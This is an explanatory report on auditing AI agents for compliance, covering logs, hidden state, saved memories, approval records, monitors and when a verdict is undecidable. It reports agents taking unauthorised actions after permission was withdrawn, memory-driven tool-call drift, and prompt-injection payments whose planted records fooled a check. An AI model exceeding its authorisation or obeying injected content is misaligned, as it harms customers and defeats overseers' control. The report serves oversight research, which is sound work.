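# What Information Auditors Need to Verify AI System Compliance, Including Hidden Internal State and Memory

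## What an auditor checks and where an AI agent keeps its state

An AI agent is a system in which software carries out actions that a language model requests, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying out a refund. The software passes each result back to the model, which then produces its next output. A compliance audit checks whether the agent's actions obeyed a stated rule, and the auditor normally works from a log, the stored record of a run. However, agents now carry a good deal of information from one task to the next in saved notes, user profiles and long conversation histories, and an action can depend on information that never reaches the auditor. Hidden state is anything that influenced an action but does not appear in the record the auditor has.

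### The elements of an audit

General audit practice predates AI and applies to it fairly well. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describe an audit that starts with objectives, scope and criteria, proceeds to collecting and verifying information, and ends with findings and conclusions. The criteria can come from a statute, a published standard or an organisation's own policies. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, stresses the auditor's independence, and suggests calling a product team's examination of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an "audit".

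Suppose a retailer lets an agent handle refunds, but the agent may refund more than €500 only if a manager approved that order beforehand and has not withdrawn the approval. This restriction is the policy, the stated rule against which the auditor judges an action. The auditor needs the version in force when the agent acted. If the retailer raised the threshold from €300 to €500 in the spring, a refund from the previous winter falls under the €300 threshold.

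Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists what the parties must settle before anyone reads a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records the auditor will need and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. A claim such as "our agent is safe" does not meet these requirements, and even more specific claims can need a lot of rewriting. Zhao starts with a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" and narrows it to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the email is sent. The new claim excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve a batch of documents at once. For the retailer,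 the scope could be a single refund or every refund above €500 in a given month, and the records might include the agent's log, the payment provider's list of refunds and whatever system managers use to approve orders.

The refund rule is also easy to check, because an auditor needs only a few facts: the amount, the order, the approval, its time and any withdrawal. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) restricts its analysis to structural policies like this one, which a machine can check from recorded fields, such as a requirement that a user approve a tool call in advance. The paper excludes rules like "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", because applying them takes judgement about meaning even when every field is present.

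### Three verdicts

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a tuple, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the verdict under the stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection of the record against later changes. The verdict is "complies" or "violates" when the auditor can determine it, and "undecidable" when the available record fits both. They prove that one missing field can make a rule undecidable, however many events the log contains.

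An "undecidable" verdict means that the available records can't establish whether a rule was broken, though it is easy to misread as a mild accusation. Two emails in a teaching case constructed by Zhao show how it differs from a violation. For the first email, the agent's own chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the firm's authorization server has a complete log for the relevant period and it contains no approval that covers the email. The email therefore violates P-7. For the second, the agent's log names no approval, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, since someone may well have approved the email. The auditor returns "undecidable", names the missing record, and reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

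One proven violation is enough to disprove the claim that every March email met the policy, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the records include all of those emails and that each one complied. Even a firm verdict covers only compliance with the stated policy, not what the approving person understood or who is legally responsible.

### How auditing differs from testing and monitoring

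An auditor can use evidence from tests before release and monitoring during operation, but to answer other questions. A test shows what a system does under conditions the tester chose. Diakopoulos notes that such work is particularly necessary for rare or high-risk situations, where nobody wants to wait for a real case. A retailer could run a thousand simulated refund requests to learn how often the agent looks for an approval, but the result would not establish what happened to a particular customer's order in March. The agent's configuration has the same limitation. In Zhao's case, the settings give the agent an email tool and include an approval step. They establish what the agent could do, but they do not establish whether the claim about March is true.

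Benchmark scores can also mislead an auditor because they usually grade outcomes. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) re-examined 456 published runs of customer-service agents for a telecoms company. The benchmark failed 231 of them, and adding a check of the agents' actions against rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391. In one run that the benchmark passed, the agent restored a phone line after reading that the line's contract had ended. Huang declines to treat the runs that no method flagged as evidence of compliance.

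Monitoring happens while the agent is working, and its strongest form is a gate that checks each proposed action and can block it. The gate has access to the proposed action and the text available to the agent at that moment. An auditor works later from the completed log, sometimes with extra records that the agent never had. This later position matters for rules such as "run a diagnostic after every repair". A gate can block a forbidden refund, but it cannot enforce that rule, because blocking actions does not make the diagnostic happen. Gates help auditors when they record their decisions. Nian and colleagues report that their gate, Aegis, blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while producing a signed record of each decision. This was a small trial of their own tool, but it suggests that collecting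 evidence at the moment of action need not be slow.

### One step of an agent

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's prompt, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and usually writes its log. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the harness as controlling what information the model receives, which tools it may call and where state is stored. The harness is therefore at least as important to an auditor as the model.

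*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A step begins when the harness assembles the working context, the text the model will receive for its next output. Codex combines general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force, instructions from the user's configuration files, details of the local machine and finally the user's message. OpenAI's server then puts the parts in order and adds a system message that it controls. Other harnesses also add saved memories to the working context. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one that builds its system prompt from modules, including the agent's identity, its behavioural rules and a memory module that holds state from earlier sessions.

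The server converts this text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that the model processes, and the model produces new tokens. These form either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "refund order 4471, €620". The harness, rather than the model, executes the request and appends the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text. This loop continues until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, which may take hundreds of calls.

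The harness adds messages and results to the session's history, and it may save some of them to memory for later sessions. It also tracks the length of the context, since every model has a maximum. Near the limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces older parts of the working context with a shorter summary or placeholder.

Codex resends the whole conversation with every request instead of relying on the server to store it. A note from last month therefore affects today's output only if something puts its content, or a trace of it, into today's context. If the auditor had the exact working context for the step that produced a refund, they could read the note there.

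### Where the state sits

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides an agent's state among four stores: working context, session history, persistent memory and the environment the agent acts on. An auditor has reason to distinguish a few more.

Session history is the transcript of one run, and it can differ from what the model received. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted agent service, which keeps an append-only log of each session outside the context window. The harness can fetch events from that log and transform them before passing them to the model. A complete log may therefore contain a manager's message that the harness had trimmed from the context by the time the agent acted. The company running the agent may also be unable to read some of the context. When Codex compacts a conversation through OpenAI's server,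 the server returns an encrypted item that carries forward the model's understanding of the earlier text. The model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary with encrypted content attached.

Persistent memory is information that a system stores in one session and can use in later ones. It can be as simple as a text file that the model writes through a tool. A user profile is a set of stored or inferred facts about a user that shape what the system does for them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that "memory" is too narrow a word for what persists. The survey also includes permissions, credentials, lists of open tasks and commitments to outside parties, and points out that such state can authorise an action as well as inform it. A stored preference can fill in the default arguments of a tool call without anyone noticing, and a saved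 credential can keep working after the user meant it to lapse.

Systems outside the agent hold the orders, the payments and often the approvals, and they can also hold the access rights an action depends on. In one arrangement in Anthropic's service, a vault stores the credentials and a proxy fetches them when the agent calls a tool, so the harness never handles them. Shah and Kathrotia recommend also keeping active approvals in a store that the agent cannot modify, because an agent can rewrite its own memory and a rollback can remove part of the session history.

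The remaining state belongs to the model and the server running it. Weights are the numbers that training produced, and they stay fixed until the developer changes the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes to produce each token, and the server discards most of them. The KV cache holds numbers that the server keeps to avoid processing earlier text again. Codex benefits from it whenever a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one. The cache normally affects only speed and cost, but a faulty rollback can leave behind entries for text that the harness has deleted.

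How much of this reaches a log depends on the operator's settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is an open standard that many tracing tools follow, so it gives a fair idea of what is usually logged. In the version current in April 2026, tools should normally record fields such as the model's name and the number of input and output tokens. The text of the input and output, the system instructions and the tool definitions are opt-in. The standard warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, which is a legitimate reason to leave them out.

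| Place | What it holds | What an ordinary log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | The text the model receives for its next output | Length in tokens; the text only if the operator turned on content logging |
| Session history | The transcript of one run | An identifier for the conversation; messages only with content logging |
| Persistent memory | Information kept for later sessions | Nothing by default; a retrieved note appears with content logging |
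| User profile | Stored or inferred facts about the user | Nothing by default; the same exception applies |
| Outside systems | Orders, payments, approvals, credentials | The agent's own calls, if the harness logs tool use |
| KV cache | Reusable numerical state for earlier text | The number of tokens read from or written to the cache |
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | The model's name |
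| Activations | Intermediate numbers for each token | Nothing |

Turning on content logging helps a great deal with the first four rows of the table, but it does not record where a sentence in the context came from. According to Shah and Kathrotia, current tracing schemas omit the sources of text, the constraints that compaction dropped and the history of memory entries. They also cite an experiment in which researchers ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the retailer's rule depends on both.

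### The €620 refund

The retailer's auditor receives the log of a single session. In it, a customer asks for a refund on order 4471. The agent calls the refund tool with that order number and €620, the payment system confirms the transfer, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The log contains no reference to a manager.

The retailer says a manager approved the refund in an earlier session, the agent saved the approval to its persistent memory, and the harness loaded that note into the working context on the day of the refund. The operator had not turned on content logging for the context, so the note is hidden state to the auditor.

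The tool call alone shows that the amount exceeds €500 and that the rule applies. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in companies, tests this situation with two evaluators. Both judge the same final action with all its arguments, but only one also sees the earlier history and surrounding context. The difference in how often they detect violations indicates how much the verdicts depend on state.

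Obtaining the note would bring the retailer's auditor closer to that better-informed position, but the rule concerns what the manager did, and the note is only the agent's account of that. Huang makes the same distinction in the telecoms example, between a contract that a retrieved record shows as ended and one that has actually ended. The two match only if the record is fresh and available. For order 4471, the auditor has to establish that a manager approved this order, that the approval came before the refund, and that nobody had withdrawn it by the time the agent paid. Can the auditor return "complies" or "violates" from the current log, and if not, which further record would settle the matter?

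## When the observable record is enough to decide compliance

The correct verdict on the €620 refund is "undecidable", because the session log fits both a history in which the refund complies with the policy and one in which it violates it. In both, a manager approves the refund of order 4471 on Monday, the agent saves a note about the approval, and on Wednesday the agent reads the note and pays the customer. Nothing happens on Tuesday in the first history, but in the second the manager withdraws the approval in the retailer's approval system and the agent's note stays as it was. The refund complies only if the approval still stood on Wednesday, and the auditor can't tell whether it did because Wednesday's log is identical in both histories.

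*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deliberately created the same situation in three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark: an address change, a return and a cancellation. The experiment withdrew the agent's permission immediately before its first change to the database. Four of the five models tested made the unauthorised change in all three of their runs, and the fifth did so once. The benchmark's scorer gave full credit for all 13 changes because it compares only the state of the database, which does not show that permission was withdrawn.

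### The condition for an exact verdict

Huang proves that a checker can be right every time if and only if all histories that produce the same observation have the same correct verdict. A history z is everything that happened in a run, including what nobody logged. The checker observes part of it, q(z), and f(z) is the correct answer to whether the run met the policy. The checker's method is a function h from observations to verdicts, and it is exact if h(q(z)) = f(z) for every possible history.

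If h is exact and two histories look the same, h receives the same input for both and returns the same verdict, which must be correct for both. Conversely, if all the histories behind each observation share a verdict, then looking up the observation in a table of those verdicts is an exact method. Huang points out that this proof establishes only that a method exists and does not show how to compute it.

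The two refund histories fail the condition, so no checker that reads only the session log can judge both correctly. A more capable model or a more experienced auditor would do no better, because the log doesn't contain the deciding fact. The auditor needs either another record or a reason to rule out one of the histories.

The second option is realistic. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves the same equivalence for software that monitors agents, but only for the histories that a particular deployment can produce. If the payment system refuses every refund above €500 unless a live approval exists for that order, the history with the withdrawn approval can't occur, and the session log is enough for a verdict of "complies". The auditor has to verify the control instead, including whether it was switched on that Wednesday and whether a refund could bypass it.

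The idea comes from research on distributed systems, in which each computer has only part of the information. Huang credits the 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, but Halpern and Moses, who co-wrote it, had already published the definition in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). That paper gives each processor a "view" at every moment. A processor knows a fact if and only if the fact holds at every moment when the processor would have the same view as it has now. By the same definition, an auditor knows that a refund complied if it complied in every history that would have produced the auditor's records.

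Applied to one log at a time, this is slightly less strict than the proposition, which covers every log a checker might receive. A log that shows a €300 refund is enough to decide compliance, because the rule doesn't apply in any history that could have produced it, but the same kind of log showing a €620 refund is not enough.

### The record that settles the refund

A further record helps with order 4471 only if it would differ between the two histories.

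| Record added to the session log | If the approval stood | If the manager withdrew it on Tuesday | Enough for a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's saved note | "Manager approved 4471" | The same | No |
| The full working context on Wednesday | The customer's request and the note | The same | No |
| The approval's status on the day of the audit | Usually "approved" | Usually "withdrawn" | No, because the status may have changed since the refund |
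| The approval system's dated history | Approval on Monday, no withdrawal before the payment | Approval on Monday, withdrawal on Tuesday | Yes, if the history is complete |

Even with the rest of the working context, the note is only the agent's own account of the approval. The approval's current status doesn't show whether it was in force at the time of the refund, a problem Halpern and Moses describe as forgetting. If a processor keeps only its present state, and two different pasts lead to that state, the state doesn't reveal which one happened. An approval marked "withdrawn" in June could have been withdrawn before the refund or long after it.

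The dated history is enough only when combined with the time of the payment, which comes from another record. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge. Someone who combines several views can rule out every history that any one view excludes. The clocks behind the two records must also agree closely enough to put the withdrawal and the payment in the right order.

The approval must also match the refund exactly. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for three agent products in which an agent's action went beyond its approval. In 12 of them, nothing had changed after the approval, but it did not cover what the agent did. For instance, the command ran with different arguments. Santos-Grueiro also describes how an auditor could misread genuine records. Someone approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8 and receives a new approval,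 but the approval's owner later revokes it. A checker that looks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, even though the live approval is for version 7 and the approval for version 8 has been revoked.

Ferrando tested what happens when a monitor lacks the label that links an approval to its incident, using eight requests to send an incident report, six of them unsafe. With all the information, two monitors together blocked the six unsafe requests and allowed the two legitimate ones. Without the incident label, one unsafe report got through because approval for incident A looked the same as approval for incident B. When the approval monitor received events only from the reporting tool, it received no approvals and blocked both legitimate reports.

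Refusing is often a sensible way for a gate to handle such ambiguity. Ferrando notes that a refusal prevents a possible violation but doesn't reveal whether the action was permitted, so it will also stop some permitted actions. An auditor has no equivalent safe choice, because calling every ambiguous refund a violation would produce false accusations. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss real violations. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose an automatic inspector that classifies AI systems as compliant or non-compliant, and warn that missing facts will lead it to pass systems that break the rules.

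An auditor can still check part of a policy when the log is incomplete. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) treats each basic fact as true, false or unknown. Its algorithm checks what it can from the log and returns a "residual policy" containing only the unresolved conditions. Any later, fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one. For order 4471, only the conditions on the manager's approval are unresolved, so the auditor reports "undecidable" and requests the order's dated history of approvals and withdrawals.

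A system can also be built so that the two histories leave different traces. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives each authorised action an "authority epoch", a version marker for the authority behind it. The component that executes the action compares this marker with the current one and rejects the action if the two differ. If the retailer's system worked this way and logged both values, a withdrawal on Tuesday would show up in Wednesday's record. The check must use the current authorisation. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a check that relied on the earlier authorisation rejected none of 112 scripted operations whose authority had gone out of date, while one that consulted the current authorisation rejected all 112. The second check also allowed all 16 legitimate operations, whose authority was still valid.

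### Judging at the time and judging afterwards

Huang adds a third position, the agent at the moment it decides, to those of the gate and the assessor who reads the finished log. The agent has the same information as the gate, but its choices include messages to the user, which Huang's gate can't refuse. The assessor sometimes needs information that neither the agent nor the gate had. For example, checking four of the twenty rules in the telecoms test requires the benchmark's information about each task's faults, which the agents never received.

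Huang proves that if the log lets the assessor reconstruct what the agent had in front of it at every step, the assessor can decide everything the agent can, and the agent can decide everything the gate can. The retailer's log doesn't allow this reconstruction. The agent had the note on Wednesday, but the auditor doesn't have it and so can't even establish whether the payment was reasonable given the agent's information.

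Huang defines precisely when an action is "grounded", which is a separate matter from compliance. A program builds a graph from the agent's context, containing the agent's observations, the claims it makes from them, and links showing what each claim rests on. An action is grounded if there is an argument for it and no later correction has undermined anything that argument rests on. In one telecoms run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB and told the customer that plenty of data remained. It then sold the customer an extra gigabyte for $2. The agent broke none of the audited rules, since it had checked the usage and the price and stayed below the 2 GB limit, but the sale was ungrounded.

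An action can also break the rule even though the agent's context supports it. If the manager withdrew the approval on Tuesday but the agent's context on Wednesday still showed it, the refund was a violation. Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of this missing information using 18 tasks in which the prompt allowed a change only while its approval and conditions held. Midway through each task, the approval or one of the conditions changed. When nobody told the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the counts fell to one and zero. Gemma 4, a smaller model, improved only from 34 to 10. The stronger models mostly obeyed the rule when they had the facts, which is useful for the retailer to know when deciding whether to change the model or the approval system.

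An auditor judging an action afterwards may hold the agent to facts that arose later. Withdrawing the approval on Thursday doesn't make Wednesday's refund a violation, because the policy refers to the approval's status at the time of payment. The auditor has to reconstruct that status, even if much more information is available by the time of the audit.

### The rule on ended contracts

The telecoms policy prohibits an agent from restoring a phone line after a record has shown that the line's contract has ended. Huang writes this as

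G ∀ℓ ( e(ℓ) ⇒ G ¬Exec(resume(ℓ)) )

where G means "from this point on, always", e(ℓ) means that a returned record has shown an ended contract for line ℓ, and Exec(resume(ℓ)) means that the agent has executed the call that restores the line. In this form the rule looks forward. When the agent reads the record, nobody can yet tell whether it will keep the rule, because that depends on the rest of the run.

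On a finished run, an equivalent rule looks backward:

G ∀ℓ ( Exec(resume(ℓ)) ⇒ ¬O e(ℓ) )

Here O means "at some point up to now". The agent may restore a line only if no record so far has shown an ended contract for it. Both formulas rule out exactly the runs in which the agent restores a line after such a record. A gate can apply the backward-looking version to each proposed restoration because it depends only on the records so far. But if the harness has discarded the old record by the time the agent proposes the call, the gate may allow a restoration that the finished log shows to be a violation.

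In the run mentioned earlier, which passed the benchmark despite such a restoration, the agent received a record at step 10 showing that line L1002 was suspended and that its contract had ended on 31 January 2025. The customer paid an overdue bill, and the agent restored the line at step 28 and transferred the customer to a human at step 37. The benchmark required only the transfer. The rule applied in 32 of the 456 runs. Agents broke it in 30 of those, and 22 of the 30 passed the benchmark.

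Huang replayed the recorded calls through a gate built from the backward-looking rule, and the gate rejected all 30 restorations. This result supports an exact guarantee for a system that includes the gate, as long as every restoration passes through it and the gate checks the same state the system then acts on. The guarantee doesn't cover the original system, which still has 30 violations. A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

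### Duties to act and facts outside the log

The rule "run a diagnostic after every repair" has no such backward-looking version, and a gate can't enforce it. When the agent makes a repair, nothing known at that moment determines whether a diagnostic will follow. An assessor with the complete run can easily tell whether the agent followed the rule. In the telecoms data, agents broke a rule of this kind in 23 of the 435 runs where it applied.

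*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a checker that applies the same formal rules during a run and to recorded logs. It shows that the two verdicts agree for rules whose violations become certain at a definite point, such as "no refund before approval", provided that the rule's assumptions about the agent's surroundings hold. By contrast, a duty to send a confirmation after each refund stays pending until the agent sends it, and counts as broken only if the session ends first. The auditor therefore has to know where the run ended, because a log that stops early makes a pending duty look broken. A stricter rule, such as "the next action must be the confirmation", lets the checker reject anything else the agent tries next.

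Some rules depend on facts about the world that the gate, the agent and the assessor cannot observe. An example is a rule against restoring any line whose contract has actually ended, whatever the records show. If two possible runs look the same to all three but differ in whether the contract had ended, then by Huang's proposition none of them can decide the rule exactly. Only a complete record of the true state of the world would solve this, and the telecoms data contains none.

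The refund policy has a similar gap, since a colleague who borrowed the manager's password would leave the same entry in the approval system as the manager would. The retailer could reword the policy to require an unwithdrawn approval from a manager's account. Auditors can check compliance with that version from the system's records, but it no longer covers borrowed passwords. Ferrando accepts a comparable tradeoff when a monitor receives an "approved" flag instead of the credential behind it. The flag is enough if the component that sets it is trustworthy and ties it to the right case.

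### Four kinds of policy

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sort policies by the information needed to check them. Refund rules can fall into any of their four classes:

| Information needed | Example | What the checker must have |
|---|---|---|
| The current call | No single refund above €1,000 | The call and its arguments |
| Earlier data | Refund only to the card that paid for the order | The original payment as well |
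| Elapsed time | The approval must be less than 24 hours old | Reliable times for the approval and the refund |
| Meaning of free text | Refund only if the customer describes a defect | The message and someone to interpret it |

Kekatos and colleagues use two bank runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, to show how a check can use earlier data as well as the current call. In both runs the agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The legitimate payment goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transactions, while in the attacked run the account number appears only in an email. An auditor can't distinguish the two runs from the transfer call alone. A check that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks in the banking tasks but also flagged 44.0% of harmless runs. A check that flagged only payees absent from earlier account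 data caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs. The harmless sample had only 25 runs, though the reduction in false flags also held across 700 runs from many models.

Earlier data helps only if the checker can tell where it came from. When the researchers planted a line formatted like an account record, the improved check accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged, because it could not distinguish the planted line from a genuine lookup result. The researchers then changed the check to use only answers to lookups that the agent had issued. The planted lines stopped working, and the check caught as many attacks as before.

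Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules about elapsed time, because the benchmarks contained no timestamps. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, the same data export passed when consent was 12 hours old and failed when it was 48 hours old. Some monitors measure time by counting recorded events instead of hours. Ferrando warns that, with these monitors, filtering out seemingly irrelevant events makes an old approval appear more recent than it is.

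Free text limits this kind of checking. Kekatos and colleagues ran their structural rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, and flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as privacy leaks or bad advice, which leave no pattern in the sequence of calls. *Sapien* (2026), a policy language for agents, has separate parts for the order of calls and for data carried between them, and passes conditions written in ordinary language to an AI classifier. An auditor can read the classifier's answer from a log, but deciding whether it was right still takes judgement.

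*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how common these needs are. The study extracted 1,361 policies from the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. A single event, such as one command or file access, was enough to check 29% of them. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, 16% depended on several events, and 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. These percentages are approximate because language models sorted the policies and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. Among the policies that depended on several events, 95% also required knowledge of the project or the current task, such as which command "run the tests" refers to. An auditor of such an agent would need both the log and the project's files as they were at the time.

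### What 456 telecoms runs establish

Huang tested a combination of several methods on one set of logs from 456 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each of 114 telecoms tasks four times, with another model playing the customer. The methods were simple stand-ins for more elaborate tools, so the results show more about how their evidence adds up than about how good each tool is.

The benchmark's outcome check failed 231 runs. The policy rules flagged 338, which brought the number of runs with at least one flag to 391. A check for unsupported actions flagged 117 runs, mostly because the agent announced that a fault was fixed when no diagnostic had come back healthy since its last change, and this raised the total to 401. A statistical monitor, trained to predict failure from the early part of a run, added six more, for 407. The gate for ended contracts added none, since the rule check had already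 found the same violations.

The monitor's agreement with the outcome check is not independent confirmation, because Huang trained the monitor on the check's labels. The two flagged 161 runs in common, whereas independent methods with the same flag rates would have shared about 93. The monitor also inherited the check's blind spot and caught none of the 30 ended-contract violations. More generally, the probability of a violation is at most the probability that the outcome check fails a run plus the probability that it passes a run containing a violation. Better outcome testing reduces only the first probability, and the second has to be measured directly.

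The remaining 49 runs, which no method flagged, were not necessarily compliant, because each method detects only its own kind of failure and some breaches are covered by none of them. For example, Huang's total leaves out a formatting rule against combining text and a tool call in one message. Agents broke that rule in 452 of the 456 runs. At most four runs kept it, so at least 45 of the 49 unflagged runs broke the written policy.

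Huang counted no violations of the limit of one tool call per message, but that does not prove much about future runs either. Because the four attempts at each task resemble each other, Huang treats the 114 tasks as the independent trials. With 95% confidence, the true violation rate is then at most 1 − 0.05^(1/114), or about 2.6%. Treating all 456 runs as independent would lower this limit to 0.66%. Both figures assume that future tasks resemble the tested ones, and neither covers requirements nobody has written down. For instance, an agent could mislead a customer by selecting only convenient facts and still pass every check in the study.

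## User profiles and saved memories that change what a system does

The agent's note about order 4471 is a single saved memory about one event. Months of use produce many more memories, which can change what the agent does even when the request and the policy stay the same. An auditor has to determine which memories affected the action under audit, often without access to the system that stores them.

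### From a remark to an action

ChatGPT saves a memory through a tool call, much as the retailer's agent pays a refund. Dash, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) that the model writes a short statement about the user, such as "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation", and sends it to a tool called bio, which stores, updates or deletes entries. A user can request this, for example by writing "remember that I'm vegetarian". The model can also save a remark without being asked if it infers that the remark may be useful later. Some products also search earlier conversations, so information that was never saved as a memory can still reach a new session.

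A large store doesn't fit into every working context, so the harness has to select from it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, set out the usual procedure. An embedding model turns each memory into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and does the same with the user's new request. The system then scores each memory by its cosine similarity to the request:

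S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Here q is the vector for the request and v is the vector for the memory, and the score is highest when they point in the same direction. The harness adds the text of the k highest-scoring memories, often only a handful, to the context along with the request.

Suppose two of the retailer's employees, Anna and Ben, each tell the agent to "sort out the return on order 5120". Anna once told it to check with her before any payment, while Ben told it that refunds under €100 don't need his confirmation. The search retrieves these notes, so the agent asks Anna for confirmation but, when Ben gives the instruction, refunds the customer without asking. Without content logging, the auditor sees only the same instruction followed by two different actions.

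A memory with a high score resembles the request, but that doesn't guarantee it should influence the response. Zhang and colleagues tested three memory frameworks and OpenClaw, a personal agent that can use tools, with truthful memories of the kind that accumulate in ordinary use. They measured "tool-call drift", in which a personal trait affects an unrelated tool call. For instance, a note that the user is impatient might lead the agent to choose less careful settings for a work task. The average failure rate rose from 5.1% without memory to over 50% with it. The test cases target this failure, so the figures don't measure how common it is in everyday use.

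They do show why a test from a fresh account can mislead. A new account has no memories to retrieve, so the model receives only the request and its general instructions, as in the 5.1% condition. For a long-term user, the same model and instructions are combined with saved memories, so a good result from the fresh account doesn't establish how the system will behave for that user.

Zhang and colleagues also built a filter that sits between the memory store and the model. In OpenClaw running GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the rate at which memories from one area of life leaked into unrelated tasks, from 27.0% to 3.5%. If a system has such a filter, the auditor needs the filter's output, because the search results no longer match what the model received.

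### A different memory, a different decision

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) provide the clearest evidence that memory alone can change a safety decision. Safety Sentry is a small guard model that reviews an agent's proposed action and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. It takes as input a saved memory, the user's task, the type of application, the earlier steps and the proposed action. The researchers collected the actions by running agents on nine real applications, including a code host, a ticketing system and a health records system, all filled with invented data.

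One test used pairs of records with the same task, tool call and earlier steps. One record in each pair had no memory, and the other had a short user profile that changed the correct decision. A cautious profile could change it from "execute" to "ask", and a permissive one could do the reverse. A third type of profile simulated a memory that someone had tampered with. A guard that ignores memory can be right about at most one record in each pair.

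| Guard | Correct without the memory | Correct with the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 88.4% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the model behind Safety Sentry before its training | 44.9% | 37.7% |

The two records in each pair differ only in the memory, so a guard that gets both right must have changed its decision because of the memory. The two accuracies imply that Safety Sentry did this in at least 75% of the pairs (88.4 + 87.0 − 100) and Claude Opus 4.7 in at least 29%. Training on examples with memories seems to explain the difference. When the researchers retrained the guard without those examples, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 74.3% on test records with memories, and by less than two points on the others.

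The profiles stated the deciding condition explicitly, but real memories are often vaguer. The pairs still illustrate why auditors need access to memories. If the retailer's policy tells the agent to ask whenever an employee has reserved a decision for themselves, an auditor who sees the action but not the memory can't tell whether the agent should have asked.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 users

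Dash and colleagues studied memories saved in real ChatGPT accounts, using data that users donated. The GDPR, the European data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers used Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to find 80 ChatGPT users who requested their copies and donated them. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The researchers searched the files for the bio tool's confirmation message, then followed links in the data back to the saved text and the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 memories from 65 participants.

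The researchers detected an explicit request in the messages that preceded only 84 of these memories, or 4%. They searched for terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that". The terms they list are English and most participants lived in Europe, so the search may have missed some requests in other languages. It would have to have missed a great many for ChatGPT not to have saved most of these memories without an explicit request.

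GPT-4o then labeled 28% of the memories as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health. About a third of participants had health information in their memories. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories. GPT-4o also labeled 52% of the memories as containing psychological information, mostly wishes and goals, and those labels matched the researchers' 93% of the time.

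According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. An auditor checking a saved health entry against that rule needs the conversation that produced it, because the entry complies only if the user asked ChatGPT to save it.

Most memories were clearly based on what the user had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories got low ratings because they were based on uploaded files that GPT-4o hadn't received. Others went slightly beyond what the user said. For example, after a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true.

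A memory can also draw on material from well before the message that triggered it. On average, 47% of the words in a memory appeared in the triggering message, and 84% appeared in that message, the rest of the conversation, or the user's earlier memories. Longer texts contain more matching words by chance, but the increase fits the researchers' suggestion that old memories shape new ones. An auditor who checks only the triggering message may therefore miss a memory's source. The study covers how ChatGPT wrote memories but does not establish which ones later affected an answer.

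### Accounts with a known history

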